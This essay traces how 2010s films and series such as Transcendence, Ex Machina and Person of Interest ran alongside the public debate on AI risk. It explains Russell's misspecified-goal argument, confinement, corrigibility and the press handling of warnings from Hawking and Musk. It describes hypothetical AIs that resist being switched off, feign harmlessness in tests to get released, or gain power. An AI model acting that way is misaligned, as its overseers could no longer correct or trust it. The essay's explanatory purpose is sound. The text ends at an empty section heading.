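# Film and television AI of the 2010s and the debate about AI risk

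## What was the AI risk debate of the 2010s, and which films and series ran alongside it?

The AI risk debate is the public and scholarly argument over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause catastrophic harm, and what to do about it. At the start of the 2010s, a few small institutes conducted most of this debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. By 2020, thousands of people, many of them leading AI researchers, had signed an open letter on the subject, and the State of California had endorsed a set of principles from a conference on the same subject.

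Film and television makers produced a lot of work about AI in the same years. Some of it reached very large audiences, and much of it dealt with questions the institutes were also studying: whether people could control a machine smarter than themselves, and what it would do if they could not.

### The main ideas

Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Beating every human at chess would not be enough, but a program that also outdid the best chemists and generals at their jobs might qualify. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Oxford institute, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of humans could come to depend on such a machine. He compared this to the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves because humans have cleverer brains.

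The idea of how a machine might get so far ahead is much older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine that surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he pointed out, this machine could design a better one. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later term "singularity" to this passage. Good's paper was more than a warning, since it opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

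Suppose the first redesign takes twelve months and each new version completes the next redesign in half the time. The second takes six months, the third takes three, and however many versions follow, they all arrive within twenty-four months of the start. But if improvements get harder to find as fast as the designer gets cleverer, every redesign takes twelve months and there is no explosion.

The argument that AI could cause harm depends on its goals. A misspecified goal is an instruction or measure of success that a system can satisfy in a way its author did not want. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point whenever its camera detects no dirt can earn points by covering the camera. An instrumental goal is something a system seeks because it helps with almost any aim, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from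 switching it off, even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Two other ideas, confinement and corrigibility, concern what to do if alignment fails. Confinement, or boxing, limits an AI's channels to the outside world to reduce the harm it can do, for instance by keeping it on a computer with no network connection and allowing only typed answers. A corrigible system lets people correct it, change it or switch it off. For example, a corrigible coffee robot stops when its owner presses the off button, even if it hasn't finished filling the cup.

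Strategic deception, which means behaving as overseers want so as to be able to pursue another aim later, makes both harder to rely on. If a program acts harmlessly in every test because passing will get it released, it looks the same to the person running the tests as a program that is harmless.

### Russell's argument about the variables left out

In November 2014 Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate each other, published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier together with replies, and the exchange produced one of the clearest short accounts of the goal problem. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) objected to talking about AI as a new kind of creature. He argued that this brought religious thinking into engineering and hid the people whose work the software depended on, such as the translators whose texts make automatic translation possible and who get no pay for them.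 He also asked his audience to imagine cheap assassination drones. He argued that it would make little difference whether terrorists or an AI sent them out, because the danger lies in the drone, the part that acts on the physical world, and that talk of an AI takeover distracts people from controlling it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was among those who replied. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) takes its title from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the hope of power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell granted that this proves nothing about AI, but he meant it for people who were sure that such machines lay centuries away. He was concerned about a machine that is very good at making decisions but works towards an objective from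 which its designers have left something out, rather than one that becomes conscious and turns evil.

Russell stated the problem mathematically. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, he wrote that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

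For example, a factory might have two variables (*n* = 2): *w*, the number of widgets it makes in a day, and *r*, the river water it draws for cooling. The river supplies 100 units a day, and a town downstream needs 60 of them. More cooling allows more output, but with diminishing returns, so *w* = 100√*r*. The owner sets the control software to maximise *w* and does not mention water, so the objective depends on one variable (*k* = 1).

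At *r* = 40, which is all the town can spare, the factory makes about 632 widgets. At *r* = 90 it makes about 949, and at *r* = 100 it makes 1,000. The software therefore takes the whole river. The last ten units add only about 51 widgets, but the objective has no penalty for taking them, so any gain is enough. If the owner had capped *r* at 40, the same software would have stopped at 632.

The software in this example is neither hostile to the town nor malfunctioning. Russell compared the situation to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He added that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. He proposed changing the goal of AI research to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He did not ask for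 regulation of basic research.

The word "often" is an important qualification in his sentence. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, argues that extreme values are likely when a system maximises or minimises something, but less obviously so when a variable only has to take some plausible value. An owner who wants exactly 500 widgets needs only 25 units of water, and the town is safe. But minimising variance can be dangerous too. Software that must make 500 widgets every day with as little variation as possible might dam the river to guard against a dry week.

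Lanier's advice to control the device works well in cases like his drones, where people know beforehand which device will do the damage. Russell's case is about software that finds its own route to an objective, and nobody would have thought to list a cooling pump as a weapon. Lanier was still partly right, because software with no pump to run cannot drain a river. Confinement rests on roughly the same reasoning.

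### How the debate reached a wider public

Much of the change came within nine months. The Future of Life Institute, a new organisation focused on large-scale risks from technology, launched at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 24 May 2014. The actor Alan Alda moderated a panel on the benefits and risks of coming technologies, which Tegmark (2014), a physicist and co-founder of the institute, describes in *FLI launch event @ MIT*.

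Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out on 3 July. The publisher's description lists boxing methods, tripwires and "instrumental convergence", the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same instrumental ones, among its topics. People in the debate soon expected each other to have read the book. In his introduction to Lanier's talk, John Brockman, the editor of Edge, named it and public remarks by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as part of what was informing the conversation. Four days after the talk appeared, MIRI complained in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that some participants had probably not had time to read the book.

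The institute held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers kept the press out so that people could speak freely. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists an afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Bostrom and Musk were among the speakers, and the questions included containment. Good's 1965 idea was now on the agenda of a meeting whose organising committee included the three founders of the London AI company DeepMind and a director of research at Google.

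The Future of Life Institute then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in machine learning, as well as Hawking and Musk. They called for research to make AI robust and beneficial because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter is mild and mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, so a researcher could sign it while thinking both remote. The signatures show that leading scientists considered safety a proper research subject, but not how many of them expected a catastrophe.

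The press covered the letter immediately. Galef announced it for the institute on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), and Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) lists coverage by the BBC, the Financial Times, Wired and others, as well as a $10 million gift from Musk for research. On LessWrong, a forum where many of the older participants wrote, the post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"* welcomed another year of "AI risk concerns going mainstream".

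In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that computers had long been unable to play at the top level. The match was evidence about AI's capability in one narrow area and did not settle any questions about AI's goals, but it gave people outside AI research a concrete example to cite.

A second conference, held in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, produced 23 principles. The Future of Life Institute reports that at least 90% of participants supported each one, but they had come to a meeting on beneficial AI, so the figure is a poor measure of opinion in the whole field. Even so, two of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* would have seemed odd at such a meeting a few years earlier. One is that systems that improve themselves recursively should be subject to strict safety and control measures, and the other is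 that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

Russell's book for general readers, *Human Compatible*, came out in 2019. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued it partly as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about, a role previously filled by a philosopher's book. People still disagreed about whether superintelligent systems pose an existential threat at all. Russell and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had also replied to Lanier in 2014, discussed that question on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in June 2020.

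### What was on screen

Earlier films had left two standard images of dangerous AI. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills members of the crew, and Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films (from 1984), makes war on humanity. In 2014, Lanier could mention Skynet in passing and expect everyone to know what he meant. HAL had become so familiar that film-makers were starting to avoid it. According to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025), the treacherous onboard computer was already a cliché when Nolan, a screenwriter on several of the works below, started on *Interstellar*.

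In the debate column, any dates for the Future of Life Institute's activities that the text above does not give come from the institute's *Our history*. The table dates films by the year of their first general release and series by the year they began.

| Year | The debate | The screen |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Small institutes in California and Oxford carry on most of the discussion | *Person of Interest* (to 2016); *Black Mirror* |
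| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opens at Cambridge | *Elementary* (to 2019) |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI | *Her*; *Rick and Morty* |
| 2014 | Spring: four scientists publish a warning tied to *Transcendence*. May: Future of Life Institute launches. July: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. November: Lanier and Russell on Edge | *Transcendence*; *Silicon Valley* (to 2019); *Automata*; *Interstellar*; *Big Hero 6* |
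| 2015 | January: Puerto Rico conference and open letter | *Ex Machina*; *Chappie*; *Avengers: Age of Ultron* |
| 2016 | March: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | *Westworld* (to 2022); *Lo and Behold* (documentary) |
| 2017 | January: Asilomar conference and principles | *AlphaGo* (documentary); *Slaughterbots* (short film) |
| 2018 | August: California endorses the Asilomar principles | *Upgrade*; *Do You Trust This Computer?* (documentary) |
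| 2019 | January: second Puerto Rico conference. Later in the year: Russell's *Human Compatible* | *I Am Mother*; *iHuman* (documentary) |
| 2020 | June: Russell and Pinker discuss existential threat | *Superintelligence* (comedy) |

Many of the books, letters and films appeared in 2014 and 2015, but the dates alone don't show that the books and letters led to the films, or the reverse. A film takes years to write, finance and shoot. *Interstellar* reached cinemas four months after Bostrom's book, but Nolan told Semafor that he began thinking about AI in 2006, when he started writing the film. *Person of Interest* had been on air for nearly three years when the book appeared. *Ex Machina* opened in Britain in the same month as the open letter, too close for either to have shaped the other.

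Showing that the debate influenced a film requires a record of contact, such as a writer naming a book or a scientist advising on the script. The connection is certain for *Slaughterbots*, because the Future of Life Institute made the film as part of its campaign against autonomous weapons and screened it at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in the month of its release.

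## Why did four scientists tie a warning about AI to the film Transcendence?

*Transcendence* opened in American cinemas on Friday, 18 April 2014. That weekend the news site Huffington Post published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014) by Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek. Russell worked on AI, and the other three were physicists. A general article about the risks of AI could have appeared in any month, but the film's release made the subject topical that weekend. The article opened by mentioning the film and two of its stars, Johnny Depp and Morgan Freeman.

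### The film and its advisers

Will Caster (Depp) and his wife Evelyn (Rebecca Hall) are AI researchers. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry on *Transcendence*, anti-technology terrorists carry out a coordinated attack on scientists and shoot Will with a polonium bullet. While he is dying, Evelyn and their colleague Max Waters (Paul Bettany) upload a copy of his mind to a computer. Once the copy has access to the internet, it becomes vastly more intelligent. It builds a huge complex where it develops new technologies, including a machine that heals every disease and injury.

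Will's apparent pursuit of unlimited power alarms Max. He joins an FBI agent, another of Will's colleagues (Freeman) and one of the terrorists to destroy the machine. They eventually persuade Evelyn to help, even though destroying it means shutting down the internet and all of the world's electricity. It appears only after Will has gone that he was trying to repair the environment. The survivors have to live without modern technology.

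The idea for the film came from the singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence. According to the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, the producer Annie Marter suggested the subject to Jack Paglen, a screenwriting teacher. Paglen had spent hours debating such ideas with his computer scientist wife and her friends. He wondered where humans would stand if the singularity created "a god who will compete with us for resources".

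The director, Wally Pfister, took the science more seriously than most film-makers do. Before shooting, he flew two Berkeley researchers, the neuroscientist Jose Carmena and the nanotechnology engineer Michel Maharbiz, to Los Angeles, where they spent ten hours going through the script line by line. In Sloan Science and Film's interview *Transcendence*, Maharbiz recalled that the art and effects staff would leave the room, make something and bring it back for approval. Carmena said the pair's main contributions were the upload equipment and the nanotechnology. The equipment had to look like brain surgery but stay mild enough for a PG-13 rating.

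Both men knew the film was far from real science. Carmena did not know whether anyone could upload even a monkey's brain. Maharbiz said the nanotechnology broke "tons of laws of thermodynamics", citing the energy needed to rebuild solar cells as fast as the film shows. He was also amused that the machine sends itself to a satellite in 32 seconds, when he couldn't download a YouTube clip in that time. Carmena thought nobody knew enough to say whether a self-aware machine would turn out well or badly, and added, "So I don't worry about this."

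The film cost about $100 million, and SF Encyclopedia describes it as a box-office disappointment. The critic who wrote the entry guesses that audiences used to clear heroes and villains may have found the film's ambiguity unsettling. Another critic, Scott Foundas, linked the film to the "culture of technophobia" behind the murderous computer of *2001*. Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* relayed his remark to engineers in the same short item as the scientists' warning. Its writer had not seen the film.

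### The argument of the article

Hawking and his co-authors began by admitting that a Hollywood blockbuster like Transcendence makes it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They said this would be a mistake, "and potentially our worst mistake ever". They mentioned the film because they expected it to put people off the subject, not as evidence for their warning.

They then turned to real advances, including self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and digital assistants such as Siri. Companies were investing more than ever, and the scientists expected the coming decades to bring far greater achievements. They argued that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so machines that magnify it might help to end war, disease and poverty. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human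 history, but that it might also be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

They sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive. In the near term, armed forces were considering weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, and the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had called for a treaty to ban them. In the medium term, AI might bring both great wealth and great economic dislocation, as Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued in *The Second Machine Age*.

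The long-term risk takes up the most space. The scientists wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, but in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". Human intelligence is not an upper limit, because no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. Machines that passed human intelligence could set off the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965. They might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and invent weapons that people cannot understand. The scientists added that the explosion "may play out differently than in the movie" but did not say how. This qualification let them use the film without having to defend the upload.

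The argument from physics shows only that such machines are possible, not that anyone will build one within decades. The article also gives no reason why a superintelligent machine would do harm. It does not mention misspecified goals, which Russell explained clearly on Edge seven months later. Some people who already followed the debate noticed how weak the case was. On one online forum, a reader complained that the article contained little argument and would not have persuaded them if they had not already been worried. Another replied that it was an argument from authority, and that nobody could reasonably expect more from six paragraphs in a popular outlet.

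The best-known passage compares AI to aliens. If a superior civilisation sent a text message saying it would arrive in a few decades, the scientists wrote, people would probably not just reply, "OK, call us when you get here -- we'll leave the lights on", yet they thought the world was responding to AI in more or less this way. The comparison works well as a complaint that people were not preparing enough, but it assumes that superintelligence is coming and that we know roughly when, while AI researchers disagreed about whether it would arrive at all. Preparation is also more worthwhile for AI, because people design AI systems and can influence what they pursue, whereas aliens would arrive with purposes of their own.

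Finally, the scientists wrote that little serious research on these questions was going on outside four institutes: the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. CSER's *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*, a notice about the article, describes Tegmark, Russell and Hawking as its advisers, and Tegmark was a founder of the Future of Life Institute. The biographical notes under the article list the scientists' university posts, books and prizes but none of these connections. A reader could easily have thought that four distinguished scientists were recommending institutes they had no stake in.

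### Who started it

Tegmark (2017) recalls in *Life 3.0* that in early 2014 he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, began holding regular brainstorming meetings at their house with dozens of students, professors and other local thinkers. The ideas the group rated highest became projects of the new Future of Life Institute, and the article was the first of them. The founders celebrated the institute's incorporation on 23 May, about a month after the article had listed it among the few places doing serious research.

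Some of the article's ideas are older than the meetings. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a talk he gave in November 2013 at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, mostly to retired people without a scientific background. He asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent notice that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He told them that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. Both ideas appear in much the same form in the article five months later.

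The article began with Tegmark's group, and two of its most memorable passages originated with Russell. Hawking's part in the writing is less clear. One blogger guessed at the time that Tegmark had both started and written the article, because it resembled an earlier piece of his. Tegmark's account supports the guess that he started it but does not establish who wrote which parts.

Russell had probably not seen *Transcendence* when he worked on the article. He was at a conference in Iceland when National Public Radio called to ask for an interview about the film, which had just come out in the United States. He had read plot summaries and reviews, but he was living in Paris, where it would not open until June.

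### The second version and Hawking's name

On 1 May the British newspaper The Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, a lightly edited version of the same text. The rest of the headline presents the article as a remark by Hawking about the film, including the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" The line beneath it mentions "a group of leading scientists", but the picture shows Hawking and the caption is about him. On 21 May a blogger reposted the April HuffPost text as *BEWARE OF SUPER MACHINES* (2014), with only Hawking's name in the heading.

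| | HuffPost, April | The Independent, 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| Order of authors | Hawking, Tegmark, Russell, Wilczek | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark, Wilczek |
| The film | "debuts this weekend" | "playing in cinemas" |
| To dismiss intelligent machines would be | "our worst mistake ever" | "our worst mistake in history" |
| The aliens send | a text message | a message |
| The four institutes | "small non-profit institutes" | "non-profit institutes" |
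| Who should ask what to do | All of us, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals" | All of us |

None of these changes affects the argument, so the headline is a more likely reason that other outlets picked up the May version. "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines" means little to someone who has not met the word "superintelligent", whereas the Independent's headline mentioned a famous scientist and a film, and included a question. Similarly, the technology site io9's headline, *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'*, names only Hawking, and the text introduces him as the world's most famous physicist before mentioning the other three. On 9 May, *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (Olney, 2014), an edition of the radio programme *To the Point*, again brought the film and Hawking's warning together.

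Io9's headline also gets the warning wrong. The scientists meant that it would be a mistake to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction, but the headline presents AI itself as the mistake. It omits their hope that AI might help end war, disease and poverty.

Hawking's name drew attention to the article, but his field was quantum gravity. The headlines left out Russell, whose name was the important one for readers who knew AI. On the forum mentioned above, a former Berkeley student gave little weight to the physicists, who were well outside their own subject, but was startled to see Russell's signature.

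### Russell and Koch on the radio

Russell had more time to explain his views on 9 May, when the American radio programme Science Friday spent nearly 27 minutes on the film. *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014) paired him with Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute for Brain Science. The programme billed them as "scientist-film critics", but Koch was not a detached critic, since the Press Herald reports that he too had advised on the film.

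Russell and Koch both found the upload absurd. Russell pointed out that the characters attach perhaps twenty-five electrodes to Will's scalp and drill into his brain a little, although a brain has billions of neurons and trillions of connections. Koch said scientists could not yet accurately simulate a worm with 302 nerve cells. They also did not know how much detail a copy would need. If it had to include every molecule at every connection between cells, uploading was "almost infinitely far removed" from being practical.

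MIRI's *Christof Koch and Stuart Russell on machine superintelligence* transcribes excerpts in which Russell supplied a step that the article had left out. If people ask a superintelligent machine to heal the sick and end suffering, he explained, the surest way to do that might be to kill everyone, because then nobody would be left to suffer. He compared ruling out such loopholes to writing tax laws, which people have tried and failed to write without loopholes for 300 years. He concluded that AI needs control, just as a nuclear chain reaction does.

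Koch agreed that AI could threaten humanity's existence, perhaps within fifty to a hundred years. He doubted that anyone should rely on programmers to write in a safeguard, because ordinary software has so many bugs. He also described a meeting where physicists voted on the biggest existential threats. They put nuclear war first, followed by runaway AI and "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying machines consume everything. An informal vote at one meeting is weak evidence of scientific opinion, but it fits with Russell's remark that senior AI researchers were privately worried but had never said so publicly.

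The World's write-up ten days later, *Scientists are starting to worry about 'conscious' machines* (2014), put consciousness in its headline, as the film had put it at the centre of the plot. But Russell had told the programme that nobody he knew in AI was seriously trying to build a conscious machine, and that if someone gave him a trillion dollars to build one, he would hand it back because he would have no idea how to begin. His worry about loopholes applies equally to machines that are not conscious.

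### How well the film fits the warning

The film fits the article best on timing. By the time Max and the government decide to act, the machine is on the internet, has surpassed every human researcher, and can be stopped only by shutting off the world's power. The scientists used their alien comparison to warn that people would leave their preparations for AI until too late, and *Transcendence* vividly shows the consequences of such a delay.

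The film also illustrates one part of the later argument, perhaps better than its makers intended. Max becomes afraid because Will keeps gaining power. But a machine would need land, energy and equipment whether its goal was to clean the oceans or to conquer the world. Power is an instrumental goal in both cases, so Max can learn very little about Will's intentions by watching him acquire it. Curing the sick doesn't settle the question either, since a hostile machine could do the same to win people's trust.

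The film is a poor guide to the source of the danger. Will starts out as a human being, with a wife he loves and, apparently, a concern for the environment. The characters therefore ask whether the program is still Will, or whether, as Max puts it, they "missed" something in the upload. Russell was mainly concerned about a machine being given an objective with something left out, which doesn't happen in the film. Will heals the sick, and the patients recover as anyone would hope. For his radio example, Russell had to change this project into an instruction that ends with everyone dead.

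The film's most determined opponents of AI are also murderers, and Will seems to have good intentions, so viewers can see the attack on him as a tragic error. The Press Herald thought there was "a decent chance" that audiences should be rooting for the machine. Maharbiz found the film fairly benign because "in the end the machine wasn't so bad". This does not refute the warning, because people who cannot tell whether a machine is safe may be right to stop it even if it turns out to have been harmless. But the film could easily make viewers more worried about people who fear AI than about AI itself.

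SF Encyclopedia offers another reading of the ending. Will expected the attack and could surely have found a way to survive it, so he must have gone along with his own destruction, perhaps because he had concluded that people would do better without him. If so, he was corrigible at the end only by choice, since he could have taken away any control his opponents had over him.

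## How did the press use films to report the warnings of Hawking, Musk and Bostrom?

A news peg is a current event that gives a journalist a reason to run a story. Films make convenient pegs because they have a release date, preceded by a trailer and interviews, and studios help reporters find something to write about. According to Scientific American's *What Chappie Says, and Doesn't Say, About Artificial Intelligence*, publicists for *Chappie*, a film about a police robot that becomes conscious, offered interviews with a roboticist who had not worked on the film.

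The four scientists had used *Transcendence* as the occasion for their own warning. From the autumn of 2014 journalists linked films to the warnings themselves, either to introduce a warning or to make a film seem timely. When the gadget magazine Stuff interviewed Alex Garland, the writer and director of *Ex Machina*, the interviewer remarked that after the warnings from Hawking and Musk he "couldn't have picked a better time" to release his film.

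Musk and Hawking were famous enough for their remarks to be news by themselves, so some articles about AI risk started from the warnings rather than from a film. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014) opened with recent remarks by Musk and Hawking and with Bostrom's new book, then turned to a survey of AI scientists.

### What Musk and Hawking said

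Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, brought up a film himself when the business channel CNBC asked him on 17 June 2014 about his investments in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious. He said he had invested to keep an eye on the field, not to make money, and that he saw a potentially dangerous outcome. "There have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator," he said, in a passage that Manchester University reproduces from The Guardian. He added that the people in the film had not expected what happened. When the interviewer asked what anyone could do about the danger, he said he didn't know.

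Musk spoke of unforeseen consequences but had no theory of what they would be. The next day Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, a short item for Entrepreneur magazine, wrote of Musk's "paranoia" about robots gone awry. Its first-person headline had Musk declaring himself afraid of a "Terminator"-like catastrophe.

Musk made his best-known remark on 24 October, when an audience member at an MIT symposium asked whether he planned to enter AI. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, he guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. He then compared AI to summoning a demon. In stories where a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, he said, it "doesn't work out".

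Musk's comparison is about the overconfidence of the man who summons the demon. But a demon is wicked before anyone summons it, so people who heard only the phrase "summoning the demon" could easily conclude that Musk expected AI to be wicked too. Three days later, Kedmey (2014) used the phrase in the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Someone at the symposium also asked about HAL 9000, and Musk said HAL would be a "puppy dog" by comparison.

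Hawking gave his most quoted warning in a BBC interview about a new speech system he was trying, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (BBC, 2 December 2014) reports that he found the primitive AI of the time very useful but thought full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He expected such a machine to redesign itself ever faster, and thought people could not compete because biological evolution is slow. This is Good's intelligence explosion, without any claim about the machine's goals. The article also quotes Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed people would stay in charge for "a decently long time".

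Neither Hawking's quoted words nor the BBC's report mentioned a film. The next day, the news agency AFP compared his scenario to the *Terminator* films in the second sentence of its story, *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (Space Daily, 2014).

### The films in the news stories

*The Next 'Avengers' Movie Might Demonize Artificial Intelligence All Over Again* (Business Insider India, 2014) discussed the first trailer for *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and appeared on the day of Musk's demon remark. It quoted his earlier comment that AI could be "more dangerous than nukes" and a passage from the *Transcendence* article about machines outsmarting financial markets. It said that Hawking and Musk had warned about AI "programmed to be malicious", and that killer robots were also the plot of the film. Neither man had mentioned programming AI to be malicious. Near the end, though, the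 writer described people becoming an "obstacle" between a robot and its objective, which requires no malice and is much closer to the argument about instrumental goals.

When *Ex Machina* opened in Britain in January 2015, reporters could question Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London who had advised on the film. Stuff asked him about Hawking's warning, and he complained that "all of the intellectual nuance" disappeared in a 20-second soundbite, but the interview didn't supply that nuance either. Garland, the film's director, was asked the same question. He took the worry to be about creating a new consciousness and said that parents do that whenever they have a child. But Hawking had been worried about a machine that improves itself faster than people can, whether or not it is conscious.

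Shanahan, a scientist, told The Sunday Post that press reports often left out the timescales, but he misstated Bostrom's view while correcting them. He said Bostrom expected human-level AI to take 100 years. Four months earlier, Bostrom had said that nobody knew how long it would take, and that the median expert in his survey gave it a 50% chance by the middle of the century.

Around the same time, io9's *Person of Interest Shows Us Why Stephen Hawking Is Worried About AI* connected the open letter to a television episode in which an AI called Samaritan has just caused a market crash. Samaritan sends a child to ask the president's chief of staff for a meeting, and when he rolls his eyes, it tells him exactly where the market will close that day. The reviewer wrote that respected scientists were urging technologists to be careful about inventing AI, and that the series gave "a good look at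 why they might be right". The rest of the review is about the plot, and Hawking is named only in the headline.

The letter had called for research into making AI do what people want. The review leaves this out and calls Samaritan's plans "evil", but doesn't discuss how it came to have them. The episode does illustrate a different warning well. The *Transcendence* article had listed outsmarting markets and manipulating leaders among the things a superintelligence might do. The episode can't show that the scientists were right, because the scriptwriters chose to make the market close where Samaritan predicts.

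Scientific American was more careful in using a film to introduce the warnings. Seth Fletcher, an editor there, went to see *Chappie* in March 2015 to see what he could learn from it about whether people should fear AI. He enjoyed it, but found its reversal of the usual formula, with good robots and evil humans, "too simplistic to count as a real argument about AI". He reported that Musk, Hawking and Bostrom thought superintelligent machines could threaten humanity's existence and that some AI researchers thought the fear misplaced. To show that the debate was worth having, he cited a real program from DeepMind that had taught itself to play 49 Atari games. He did not explain why a superintelligent machine might do harm, but he also did not take a wrong explanation from the film.

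When *Age of Ultron* was released that spring, one headline contrasted particularly sharply with the quotation under it. Silicon UK's *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking* began with film fans shifting uncomfortably in their seats. Hawking had told a conference in London that computers would overtake humans within the next 100 years, and that people would then need to make sure the computers "have goals aligned with ours". Another article about the film, Zehr's *'Avengers: Age of Ultron' and the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, repeated io9's mistake of the year before by reporting that Hawking had called AI itself possibly the "worst mistake in history".

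*Terminator Genisys* followed in the summer. On 9 June 2015 HuffPost (2015) compared current advances in AI to Skynet and described the open letter as a call to ensure that AI poses no existential threat, which goes well beyond the letter's actual request. On 28 July Latin Post's *Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak Warn Against Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (2015) used *Genisys* and *Ex Machina* to introduce a different letter, in which more than a thousand signatories warned about autonomous weapons. The report defined these weapons correctly and quoted the letter's claim that they were nearly feasible. But the signatories were worried about weapons that armies would use on purpose, not about machines that make war on their makers, as Skynet does.

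Most of these articles named the famous figures and repeated the conclusion that AI could be catastrophic, but they usually left out the reason. The journalists were not always to blame. Musk's remarks and Hawking's BBC interview contained little about an AI's goals, so a reporter looking for an explanation had little to use except a film.

### Counting the coverage

A handful of articles cannot show what newspapers usually printed. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz collected every New York Times article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in all, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list appeared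 in it.

The share of articles mentioning AI rose steeply from late 2009, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. As a share of articles about AI, fear of losing control of it was more than three times as common in recent years as in the 1980s. It was still rare, with 231 mentions in thirty years, or fewer than 3% of the paragraphs.

These figures are rough. Because the concerns were so rare, Fast and Horvitz counted one as present if a single worker had ticked it. When they checked this rule for concern about military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs it selected did not express that concern. Requiring two workers to tick it removed all the false cases but missed 41% of the true ones. They also trained a program on the newspaper paragraphs, ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise in talk of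 losing control of AI. This makes it less likely that the trend was peculiar to one newspaper.

The rise in coverage began years before *Transcendence*, so the films of 2014 and 2015 cannot have started it. Fast and Horvitz do not claim to know the cause, but they point to two possible causes, progress in machine learning and a front-page story about a scientific meeting on AI's long-term future.

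The study cannot show whether films distorted the warnings. It defines "loss of control" with the example "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios", so a paragraph explaining misspecified goals and a joke about the Terminator would both count as "loss of control". Testing the complaint about film imagery would require separating the two.

### Did the film images do harm?

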